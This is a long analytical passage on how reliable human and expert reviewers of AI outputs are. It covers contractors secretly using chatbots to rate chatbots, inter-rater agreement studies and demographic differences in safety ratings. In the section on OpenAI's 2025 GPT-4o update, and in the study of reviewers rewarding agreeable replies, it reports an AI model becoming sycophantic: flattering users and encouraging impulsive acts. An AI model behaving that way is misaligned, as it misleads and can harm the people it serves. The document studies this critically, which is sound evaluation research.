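An expert who is bored or short of time can also ask a chatbot for the verdict. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, who all said reviewers were not allowed to use AI. Two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor had wanted "a little boost" and felt "no joy in the work".

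These accounts are anonymous, but Mercor has confirmed part of the story. It told Cox that it prohibits using language models and immediately removes any expert it catches using one for a task. According to Futurism, its spokeswoman also told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. Nobody has published the share of verdicts affected. Better pay may not be enough to prevent this use of AI, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions rates above $50 an hour on some of the OpenAI work.

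Reviewers who use AI are hard to catch. An internal document tells the people who check contractors' work not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and not to tell contractors what made them suspicious. Instead, they look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and work that arrives very quickly. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that the best recent models detect AI prose much better than the document implies. But if a contractor asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and clicks on the one it names, there may be no text to examine.

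When reviewers use the same AI system, their verdicts are no longer independent, even if they never speak to each other. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect among professional reviewers. Suppose three experts are each right 85% of the time and err independently, so their majority is right 94% of the time. If two of them start copying the verdicts of the same chatbot, which is also right 85% of the time, they always form the majority. The third expert can then never change the result, and the panel's accuracy falls to 85%.

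The damage is worse if the reviewers consult the chatbot whose work they are checking. Suppose each of three pharmacists has a 90% chance of noticing that the ibuprofen reply omits the kidney warning. If they work independently, a majority will notice 97% of the time. If two of them instead rely on the same chatbot to check its reply, and it repeats the omission and rates the reply safe, the majority will pass the reply every time. The developer then has only one independent opinion but believes it has three.

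Ordinary quality checks might make such a panel look better. Copied verdicts agree perfectly, so a developer that measures agreement will see higher reliability scores while the verdicts become less valid. It might even dismiss the honest pharmacist because she keeps disagreeing with her colleagues.

AI advice can also improve accuracy. If the chatbot in the three-expert example were right 95% of the time, copying it would raise the panel's accuracy from 94% to 95%, but the developer could then use the chatbot alone and save the experts' wages. Epoch used AI more sensibly when it flagged possible errors in FrontierMath with an AI-assisted review, then planned a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. Epoch knew which judgments came from the AI and which from people. A developer whose reviewers use AI secretly doesn't know this, so it can't tell how many independent opinions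 it has or avoid having a model judge its own work.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating results too. That may be true when several people judge each output, but not when only one expert does.

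## How far experts agree with one another

A contractor who picks replies at random will often disagree with careful colleagues, and outvoting that contractor improves the result. But careful experts also disagree with one another, and whether a bigger panel would help then depends on why they disagree.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Some disagreement between experts is random, as when one misreads a sentence or gives a reply 6 out of 10 on Monday that she would have given 7 on Friday. Some comes from strictness, when one expert consistently marks lower than another even though both would rank the replies the same way. The rest is principled, because the experts want different things from a reply, and they would rank the replies differently again a week later.

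In this invented example, three raters score five chatbot replies to a person who says she feels hopeless. Each cell shows their three scores out of 10, then the average.

| Reply | Deserved score | Random variation | Different strictness | Principled disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4, 2, 3: average 3 | 5, 3, 2: average 3.3 | 9, 1, 5: average 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3, 5, 4: average 4 | 6, 4, 3: average 4.3 | 8, 2, 5: average 5 |
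| 3 | 5 | 5, 6, 4: average 5 | 7, 5, 4: average 5.3 | 5, 5, 5: average 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7, 6, 5: average 6 | 8, 6, 5: average 6.3 | 2, 8, 5: average 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6, 6, 8: average 6.7 | 9, 7, 6: average 7.3 | 1, 9, 5: average 5 |

Averaging the raters' scores removes most of the random variation. Each rater is wrong about at least three of the five replies, but the average is right about four and close on the fifth.

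Averaging the scores doesn't remove differences in strictness. The averages are all a third of a point too high, and they would be further off if the panel had another lenient member. The order of the replies is still correct, so this is harmless if the developer only wants to know which reply is better and the same three people score all of them. If different people score different replies, the order can be wrong, because a 5 from the first rater means the same as a 2 from the third. The developer can correct for this without hiring anyone by comparing each score with that rater's own average, as long as all the raters see a similar mix of replies.

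In the last column, the first rater wants a cautious reply that sends the person to a crisis line, the second wants one that keeps her talking, and the third gives both aims equal weight. They have no agreed score for the average to approach. Reply 3, which all three find mediocre, gets the same average as reply 1, which one rater thinks excellent and another thinks dangerous. Adding a hundred raters with the same mix of views would produce the same row of fives, while changing the mix would change which reply scores highest.

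A developer can separate random variation from the other two kinds of disagreement by having each rater score some replies twice, a few weeks apart, and measuring how much the rater's own scores change.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested agreement among experts on mental health, where mistakes can be fatal. The team, mostly from Stanford University, wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. The messages varied in severity and in how directly the user described the symptoms. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message.

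Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. They then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each reply.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
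| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The ICC for a single psychiatrist's scores was well below 0.40 on every factor, and a common rule of thumb classes anything under 0.40 as poor. Even on correctness, only about a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. Psychiatrists also disagree when they diagnose patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

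Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%. The gap was widest on "boundaries", or how clearly a reply conveys the limits of what an AI can do. A's average score on this criterion was 3.82 and C's was 2.13.

Differences in strictness alone could have produced the negative alpha on this factor, which Jafari and colleagues interpret to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. If one rater gave every reply a 4, another a 3 and the third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater's score ever fell when another's rose. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies and to 96% of those that psychiatrist A scored 4, so C's score hardly depended on A's.

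In interviews after the scoring, the experts explained why their scores differed. C gave a high mark only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, reasoning that an AI can't know who is reading or how isolated that person is. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, while C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another. Psychiatrist B worried about replies that were safe but so cold that the user would close the chat and not try again.

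These differences are principled, but the scoring guide probably made them worse. It defined a 2 on boundaries as a reply that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that clearly stated the AI's role and recommended professional care where needed. A reply that recommended a psychiatrist, didn't overstep and never mentioned being an AI fitted neither description, so A and C could each use the guide to defend their score. Asking separately whether the reply had a disclaimer and whether it needed one would have confined the disagreement to the second question.

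The paper is also inconsistent about the two harm scales. In the scoring guide, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, but the results section treats high scores as signs of more harm and concludes that C thought the replies more dangerous and less adequate than the others did. If the psychiatrists followed the guide, C thought the replies were the safest, with an average severity score of 4.73 against A's 4.32 and B's 3.94. In that case, no single correction for strictness would align C's scores with the others', because C was the most lenient about harm but the strictest about empathy and boundaries.

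Jafari and colleagues' headline finding is that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. They measured disagreement by how far scores lay from the panel's average for each reply. The distance was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. It was slightly higher, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point. The poor agreement on harm in general matters more to a developer, because that is where it would most like to trust an expert.

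### Whether a larger panel would help

A formula links the table's two ICCs for each factor. Suppose the replies differ in quality with variance T, and each rater adds an independent error with variance E. The ICC for one rater is

r = T / (T + E).

Averaging k raters leaves T unchanged and cuts the error variance to E/k. Substituting this gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability R of the panel's average:

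R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

(The effective panel size formula has a similar denominator, but r there was the correlation between errors, which should be low, whereas r here should be high.) For correctness, r is 0.204, and the formula gives 0.43 for three psychiatrists, which matches the study's result.

| ICC for one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters | 16 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
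| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

If a single expert's ICC is 0.2, a developer needs 16 experts per reply to reach a reliability of 0.8. Replacing three such reviewers with one preserves reliability only if the new reviewer's ICC is at least 0.43. These figures matter most when someone acts on the verdict about a single reply, such as a nurse deciding whether to send a chatbot's draft to a patient. They matter less when comparing two models over hundreds of replies, because random errors also cancel across replies, and differences in strictness cancel if the same people score both models.

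Jafari and colleagues claim that a larger pool of reviewers can't resolve the disagreement they found. By the formula, reliability would reach 0.8 with ten psychiatrists for active listening and with 42 for boundaries. Another 42 psychiatrists recruited in the same way would then produce similar averages. The developer would know fairly well what psychiatrists think overall, including what share of them insist on a disclaimer. The claim is sound in that the developer still wouldn't know whether they are right to insist. An average of 3 might also describe a standard that no psychiatrist holds.

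But three raters can't show how common each view is. Perhaps a third of psychiatrists share C's strictness about disclaimers, or perhaps almost none do, in which case a larger panel would outvote C. The researchers chose psychiatrists who differed in specialty and outlook, which probably lowered agreement below what three randomly chosen psychiatrists would have reached. No rater scored the same reply twice, so some of the apparent difference in outlook could be ordinary inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur and ask for replication with other panels.

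They also doubt that more training would help, because the experts had understood the instructions and disagreed about values. But Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed far more when they had detailed guidelines, so stricter rules could probably raise agreement here too. A rule such as "no score above 2 without an explicit disclaimer" would immediately bring A and C into agreement, but it would do so by deciding the question for them, and the developer would be responsible for that decision.

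They suggest instead that experts state their approach before they start, so that the developer can keep each school of thought's scores separate. A crisis line, for example, could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose priorities match its own. This would make principled disagreement visible, but the developer would need several experts from each school to tell its view from one member's habits, which would move the developer back towards a large panel.

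### Single raters behind published averages

In Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues' *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2026), 15 counselling experts, 11 of them with at least ten years' experience, rated 18 Japanese conversations in which one AI played the counsellor and another the client. The experts' average ratings appear fairly reliable, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.79 to 0.84 on four of the five scales, including empathy and overall quality. A single expert's ratings had ICCs of only 0.20 to 0.26 on the same four scales.

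The averages are too high to be read as the reliability of the study's scores. They match the Spearman–Brown result for 15 raters, but only eight to ten experts rated each conversation. With nine raters, the result would be about 0.69 to 0.76. For this reason, Kiuchi and colleagues warn that the averages are only descriptive.

The experts barely agreed on the fifth scale, where a single expert's ICC was 0.03. This scale measured how well the counsellor responded when the client argued against changing. The simulated clients, whom the experts described as compliant, formal and repetitive, hardly ever did this, so the experts had little to rate.

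The formula also works in reverse. If the average of k raters' scores has reliability R, one rater's reliability is R / (k − (k − 1)R). In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists scored reports on 60 real outpatient cases. The reports were written by 16 AI models and 60 practising physicians, and the specialists didn't know which were which. The five-rater averages had ICCs from 0.748, for instructions on taking the medicine, to 0.940, for the Western diagnosis. These imply ICCs of about 0.37 and 0.76 for a single specialist. That is much better than the psychiatrists managed, but a developer who kept only one of the five would lose a lot of reliability on the weaker scales.

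Xie and colleagues also calculated reliability separately for AI and physicians' reports. The five specialists' average score for the herbs in a prescription had an ICC of 0.908 for AI reports and 0.667 for physicians' reports, which implies ICCs of 0.66 and 0.29 for a single specialist. The same specialists used the same scoring guide for both, so their skill can't explain the gap.

A more likely explanation is that the AI reports varied more in quality. The best general models outscored the physicians, while BianCang, a model specialised in Chinese medicine, gave the same diagnosis in 42 of its 60 reports. If each specialist's error variance was 0.5 for both sets of reports, a variance in quality of 1.0 among the AI reports and 0.2 among the physicians' would produce almost exactly these two figures. If a chatbot improves until all its answers are fairly good, its reviewers' ICC should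 therefore fall, even if they judge as carefully as before.

### Two clinicians and two safety rates

When experts give yes-or-no verdicts, differences in their strictness directly change the share of outputs that pass. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for testing models, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four models then replied. A reply was safe if it noted the missing information, qualified its advice or included a question, and unsafe if it gave a confident answer anyway.

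Two independent clinicians judged the same 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. One passed 52% and the other 70%. They agreed on 37 replies (kappa = 0.47). The more lenient clinician passed 11 of the 13 replies they disagreed on, and the stricter one passed the other two.

If the developer released a model only when at least 60% of such replies were safe, the model would pass on the lenient clinician's ratings and fail on the strict one's. A company with Husain's single expert judge would get one of these results and not know the other was possible. With both clinicians, it would at least see that the safety rate is uncertain by 18 percentage points and that testing more replies wouldn't remove this uncertainty.

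The gap may come from how the two clinicians graded replies to cut-off messages, rather than from general strictness. The software that shortened the messages often cut them off in the middle of a word. Of the 38 replies to such messages, the strict clinician passed 16 and the lenient one 26. Of the 12 replies to messages that ended naturally, the strict clinician passed ten and the lenient one nine. Perhaps only the strict clinician expected the chatbot to notice that a message had broken off. This is a guess from small numbers, and Afrasyab, a physician at a Swedish company and the paper's only author, doesn't report interviews that could confirm it. If it is right, one line in the instructions about cut-off messages might have closed most of the gap.

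On a panel of three, the choice of one member can decide which standard the majority applies. Afrasyab also judged the replies and agreed with the strict clinician on 47 of the 50, so the majority passed 54% of them. A third clinician who judged like the lenient one would have raised the pass rate to close to 70%.

### Agreement among lay reviewers

Crowd workers also disagree a great deal. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues' *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether a chatbot leaves users in control of their own decisions, for example by asking what they mean before it acts or by declining to choose their career for them. For this benchmark, 468 crowd workers rated 900 AI replies, about five times each. Alpha was 0.320 between each worker and the average of the others who rated the same reply. Two individual workers would agree less, because an average is steadier than one person's rating.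 If all the workers are equally good and err independently, alpha for a pair would be roughly 0.2.

OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' average (alpha of 0.583) better than the workers themselves did. When Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed cases where o3 and the crowd differed, they usually sided with o3. They suspect that the workers had too little time or subject knowledge, and they recommend trying experts, such as professional teachers for replies meant to help people learn.

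The crowd's 0.2 and the psychiatrists' 0.087 to 0.295 are not enough to conclude that psychiatrists agree no better than crowd workers, because ICC and alpha both depend on how much the outputs differ in quality, as the Chinese medicine reports showed for ICC. Replies that either ask a clarifying question or don't are easier to tell apart than 360 fairly competent replies about mental health. Even within the psychiatry study, with the same three raters, the spread of scores on boundaries was 0.92 points for GPT-5's replies and 0.76 for Grok-4's.

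Kappa has a similar weakness. Suppose two reviewers agree on 90 of 100 outputs, and on the other ten, each passes five that the other fails. If each passes 50 of the 100, kappa is 0.80. If each passes 90, kappa is 0.44, because two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. A team that tests its reviewers on a very good model can therefore get a much lower kappa than a team that uses a mediocre one, even if the reviewers agree equally often.

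To compare experts and crowd workers fairly, both groups must judge the same outputs under the same instructions, as in the study of empathy, where experts agreed with one another more than the crowd agreed with them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, made this kind of comparison with political texts instead of AI outputs. They took one labelling task from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts for each task. The three authors, all doctoral students with training in political science, labelled the texts separately and without discussing hard cases. They followed the same written rules as the 165 crowd workers and 13 AI models that also labelled the texts.

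The crowd workers agreed with the trained coders substantially less than the AI models did, but they also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the trained coders. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of rules, the trained coders agreed more often. Both results suggest that some disagreement comes from the text or the rules and has little to do with who is reading. A developer that replaces its crowd with trained people can expect less carelessness, but the change won't make ambiguous outputs clearer. Before paying a specialist, it could find many of these outputs cheaply by checking where its lay reviewers disagree.

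### When agreement is misleading

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so any error they share counts as a real difference between outputs. Suppose that 30% of the variation in a single reviewer's scores comes from the medical quality of the replies, 30% from how fluently they read and 40% from random error. Fluency is unrelated to medical quality in this example, but every reviewer rewards it equally. One reviewer's ICC is 0.60. A panel of nine has an ICC of 0.93, which most researchers would call excellent, yet only 47% of the variation in its average score comes from medical quality. Adding more reviewers would bring the ICC closer to 1 but could never raise that share above 50%.

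AI judges can agree with one another and still disagree with experts. Afrasyab had four models from different companies judge the same replies as the clinicians, and all four approved 31 of them. The strict clinician rejected eight of those 31 and the lenient one rejected five. In the counselling study, four AI judges each scored every conversation three times. On overall quality, the ICC between runs of the same judge ranged from 0.51 to 0.82, but every judge scored the conversations higher than the experts did, by more than one point out of five. According to Kiuchi and colleagues, the AI judges often rewarded a respectful tone and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts criticised shallow responses to the client's feelings.

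Reviewers can pick up a shared error from the training meant to make them consistent. Jafari and colleagues gave this as a reason for not extending their 90-minute session, since experts who talk for long enough may settle on one view, and their scores then measure conformity. If a senior pharmacist wrongly convinces four colleagues that a warning is out of date, the panel's agreement and its false acceptances will both rise. A developer can guard against this by collecting scores before and after the discussion, then checking the outputs on which people changed their minds against an outside source, such as a current prescribing guide.

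## Lay and expert verdicts on taste, offence and values

When a developer wants to know how users will react to an output, the correct verdict is the users' own. Even a skilled, careful and unanimous panel can be wrong simply because its members differ from the users.

### A panel that misses the objectors

Suppose again that 30% of users would find the joke about the groom's stammer offensive, and that the developer asks three users chosen at random. The chance that none of them objects is 0.7³, or 34%, so about a third of such panels would give the developer no hint of a problem. A majority would object in only 22% of panels.

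A larger panel solves this problem if the developer keeps choosing people at random. With ten people, the chance of missing every objector falls to 3%. With a hundred, the estimated share of objectors will usually fall between 21% and 39%.

But suppose the developer hires experts from a group in which only 10% would object. Three of them have a 73% chance of approving the joke unanimously. A panel of a hundred would usually estimate that between 4% and 16% of people object, and a panel of a thousand would estimate between 8% and 12%. A larger panel gives a more precise estimate, but only of how people like the experts react. Their expertise helps only if they can predict how other people react.

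This matters in practice only if people from different backgrounds give noticeably different verdicts.

### Background and safety ratings

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the US to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 who had worked carelessly. An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a group of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. Only the expert saw a problem in 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%.

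The crowd seems to have missed a great deal, though probably less than the majority vote suggests. A third of individual ratings were "unsafe", but a conversation that 40% of raters call unsafe still counts as safe. The experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so the experts' labels partly reflect company policy. The two groups would probably disagree less often about ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose a sample with many unsafe ones.

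Experts were more lenient than crowd workers in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016). Waseem had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets, then gave the same tweets to workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower. The activists found racism or sexism in about 15% of the tweets, while the workers, by majority vote, found it in 26%. Agreement between the two groups (kappa) was only 0.34, but it was 0.70 when Waseem counted only the tweets on which all the workers agreed, which were presumably easier to judge.

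Politics can affect these verdicts too. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), 109 crowd workers labelled sexist tweets, and their political leanings, personalities and sexist attitudes predicted how well they agreed with experts. A developer that keeps only the lay reviewers who match an expert answer key may therefore be unknowingly selecting them partly for their politics.

More recent studies find similar differences in verdicts on AI outputs. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. The raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Between a woman and a man, the probability that the woman gave the higher harm score was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest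 compared with the oldest.

These small differences can change a panel's verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five, drawing one panel from a single ethnic group and the other from everybody else. Of 450 images that might show bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters were each likely to flag between 24 and 28 (about 6%) that the other panel would pass. The difference would barely show in an average over all 450, but two dozen images is a lot for a developer trying to find offensive images before its users do.

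Five raters with training in safety policy had already judged the same images. They missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters caught, but did better on violent and sexually explicit ones. This reverses the DICES result, in which the experts flagged more than the crowd. The scoring method may explain part of the reversal. Rastogi and colleagues asked each person how harmful an image was to them and how harmful others would find it, then used the higher score. They also deliberately chose images on which the policy raters had disagreed. Nobody recorded the policy raters' backgrounds, so the study can't separate the effect of their training from that of who they were.

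The wording of the question also affects how much groups differ. When raters judged how harmful others would find an image, rather than how harmful they found it themselves, the gap between women and men shrank from 0.55 to 0.52, and the gap between Black and white raters from 0.57 to 0.53. A developer could make a small panel's background matter less by asking about other people's reactions, but the reviewers would then be guessing. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that the difference between these two kinds of rating varied across groups, which suggests that people have different ideas of how sensitive others are.

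In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, while age, politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. Politics and ethnicity did affect ratings of emotional awareness, which conservatives rated 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a statistical model of odds, so they probably aren't differences in the scores themselves. The replies came from a small model without safety filtering and were probably cruder than a current commercial chatbot's.

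Ali and colleagues then used the ratings to train other models. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict, which suggests that the minority ratings contained useful information.

People's chatbot preferences vary more by age than by politics or ethnicity. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK each talked to two unnamed chatbots at once and compared them. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second of 28 among British people under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

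The characteristic that matters therefore depends on the question, and a panel of three can't be balanced by gender, age, ethnicity and politics at once. One member can't represent a whole group either. In the study of chatbot text, agreement on toxicity was low among both women and men (alpha was 0.38 for each), so a woman on the panel would often disagree with other women.

Even a large and varied lay sample can reveal little about a chatbot's safety. In Petrova and colleagues' study, people declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing the better chatbot overall, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. They had chosen their own topics, and most of their conversations probably gave them little reason to think about safety. A developer that wants to know whether its chatbot is dangerous would learn more from fewer people who ask it difficult questions.

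### Trained writers and ordinary readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared expert and lay taste in literature. For the study, 28 writers recruited from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages from each author.

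The researchers then paired each human passage with an AI one. Three of the trained writers and about 20 lay readers with college degrees judged each pair without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They compared the results with the human passages from the first round.

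| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained writers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, before fine-tuning | 27% | 57% |
| Author's style, before fine-tuning | 29% | 51% |
| Writing quality, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Author's style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

The first two rows are converted from the study's odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme. For writing quality before fine-tuning, trained writers chose the human passage about 73 times in 100, or about three to one. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this result as a roughly eightfold preference for human prose, based on an odds ratio of 0.13. That ratio divides the odds that an AI passage wins by the odds that a human one does, which squares the preference when the choice is between two passages.

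After the AI was fine-tuned, the trained writers went from clearly preferring human prose to mildly preferring AI prose. They evidently had no fixed preference for human writing, at least when they didn't know who had written it. But they may have applied the same standard in both rounds and found fewer faults in the AI passages in the second. In the first round, the more confidently a detection program classed a passage as AI-written, the less the trained writers liked it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this link. The program identified 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards.

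A developer therefore can't assume that experts' opinion of AI prose will hold when the model changes. The size of the shift is uncertain because the second round covered fewer authors and only one of the three models. All three models have since had several successors.

The trained writers also agreed with one another more than the lay readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for writing quality in the first round. The lay readers' overall lean towards AI was too large to be chance, so they weren't clicking at random. They probably disagreed because they wanted different things from a passage. The trained writers may have agreed partly because they had similar educations. The same 28 people also wrote the human passages, so they may have favoured a style they had all learned, but that can't explain why they preferred the AI passages in the second round.

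A literary magazine would probably want the trained writers' verdicts, while a publisher of cheap paperbacks might learn more from the lay readers, who preferred the AI's writing in both rounds. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. That is close to the lay readers' 57% before fine-tuning, although people who choose to take a quiz aren't a random sample either.

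### The update that users liked

Lay approval can also mislead a developer about what is good for the people who give it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

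OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release of a ChatGPT update despite doubts from some in-house experts. The update did well in the company's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and the people given the new version seemed to like it. The in-house experts were experienced model designers who knew the company's rules for ChatGPT's behaviour well. After talking to the model, some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead with the release, and later described this as "the wrong call".

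The users who liked the update may have reported their feelings accurately. Someone who hears that her plan to quit her job tomorrow is brilliant may well click thumbs-up, and may not regret the advice until weeks later. A test that records only her immediate reaction can't detect the harm. Averages can also hide it if most people only ask the chatbot for recipes and a few ask it for advice during a crisis.

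OpenAI had also used its users' approval both to train the update and to test it. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals, and OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then used the same kind of click as one of its measures. If users' clicks reward flattery, training on them makes the model more flattering, and testing with them makes that look like an improvement. The clicks in the test were therefore not independent evidence that the update was better.

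On his blog, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule its experts. That is a fair criticism of this decision, but it doesn't show that the experts could have replaced the users. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and some of the experts were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

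OpenAI also doesn't say how often its experts had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and the experts have doubts about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would have doubts about eight bad ones and 27 good ones, so most of their warnings would be false alarms. Investigating each warning for a few days would still make sense, because the delay would do far less harm than releasing a harmful update to everyone.

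Users also helped to expose the problem. Their clicks had made the update look good, but OpenAI reached its conclusion after watching many more people use it for two days, based partly on their feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used users' feedback. On this view, OpenAI could have kept listening to users but interpreted their clicks more carefully.

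### How much lay reviewers reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, measured how strongly lay reviewers prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, using three large collections of human choices between AI replies. An AI grader scored how far each reply agreed with what the user had claimed. The researchers then took the percentage of choices in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

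| Who chose | Gap in favour of agreeable replies | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers for Anthropic | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Public voters on Chatbot Arena | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for more agreeable replies was weak in all three collections. Many pairs of replies were equally agreeable, especially in Community Alignment, which made the gaps smaller. Excluding those ties, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Some of these choices were sensible, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right.

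The most concerning results come from voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare chatbots. They favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, where flattery could do real damage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative groups of reviewers might help. This is plausible, but the three groups also saw different conversations and followed different instructions, so broader recruitment may not explain why the third group's annotators were less keen on agreement.

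Even a weak preference for agreement can affect training. A model that learns from thousands of choices may learn, as a general rule, that agreeing with the user earns a reward, even if most of the agreement in those choices was justified.

### Who the lay reviewers were

The best argument for having lay reviewers judge taste and offence is that they resemble the people who will use the product or be harmed by its mistakes. Even under Coyne's authority model, a lay panel has standing only if it is random or representative. The lay reviewers in these studies only partly met that standard.

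| Study | Lay reviewers | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem | CrowdFlower workers | No selection |
| Aroyo and colleagues | 104 people in the US, after exclusions | Aimed for equal numbers by age and ethnicity, but 49 were from Generation Z |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 637 people on Prolific | Similar numbers in 30 groups |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people on Prolific in the US and Germany | Aimed for balance by gender, age, ethnicity, politics and country |
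| Petrova and colleagues | 23,404 people on Prolific in the US and UK | Recruited by group, then weighted results to match the census |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 516 people on Prolific from the US and UK | College degree, native-born, perfect record on the site |

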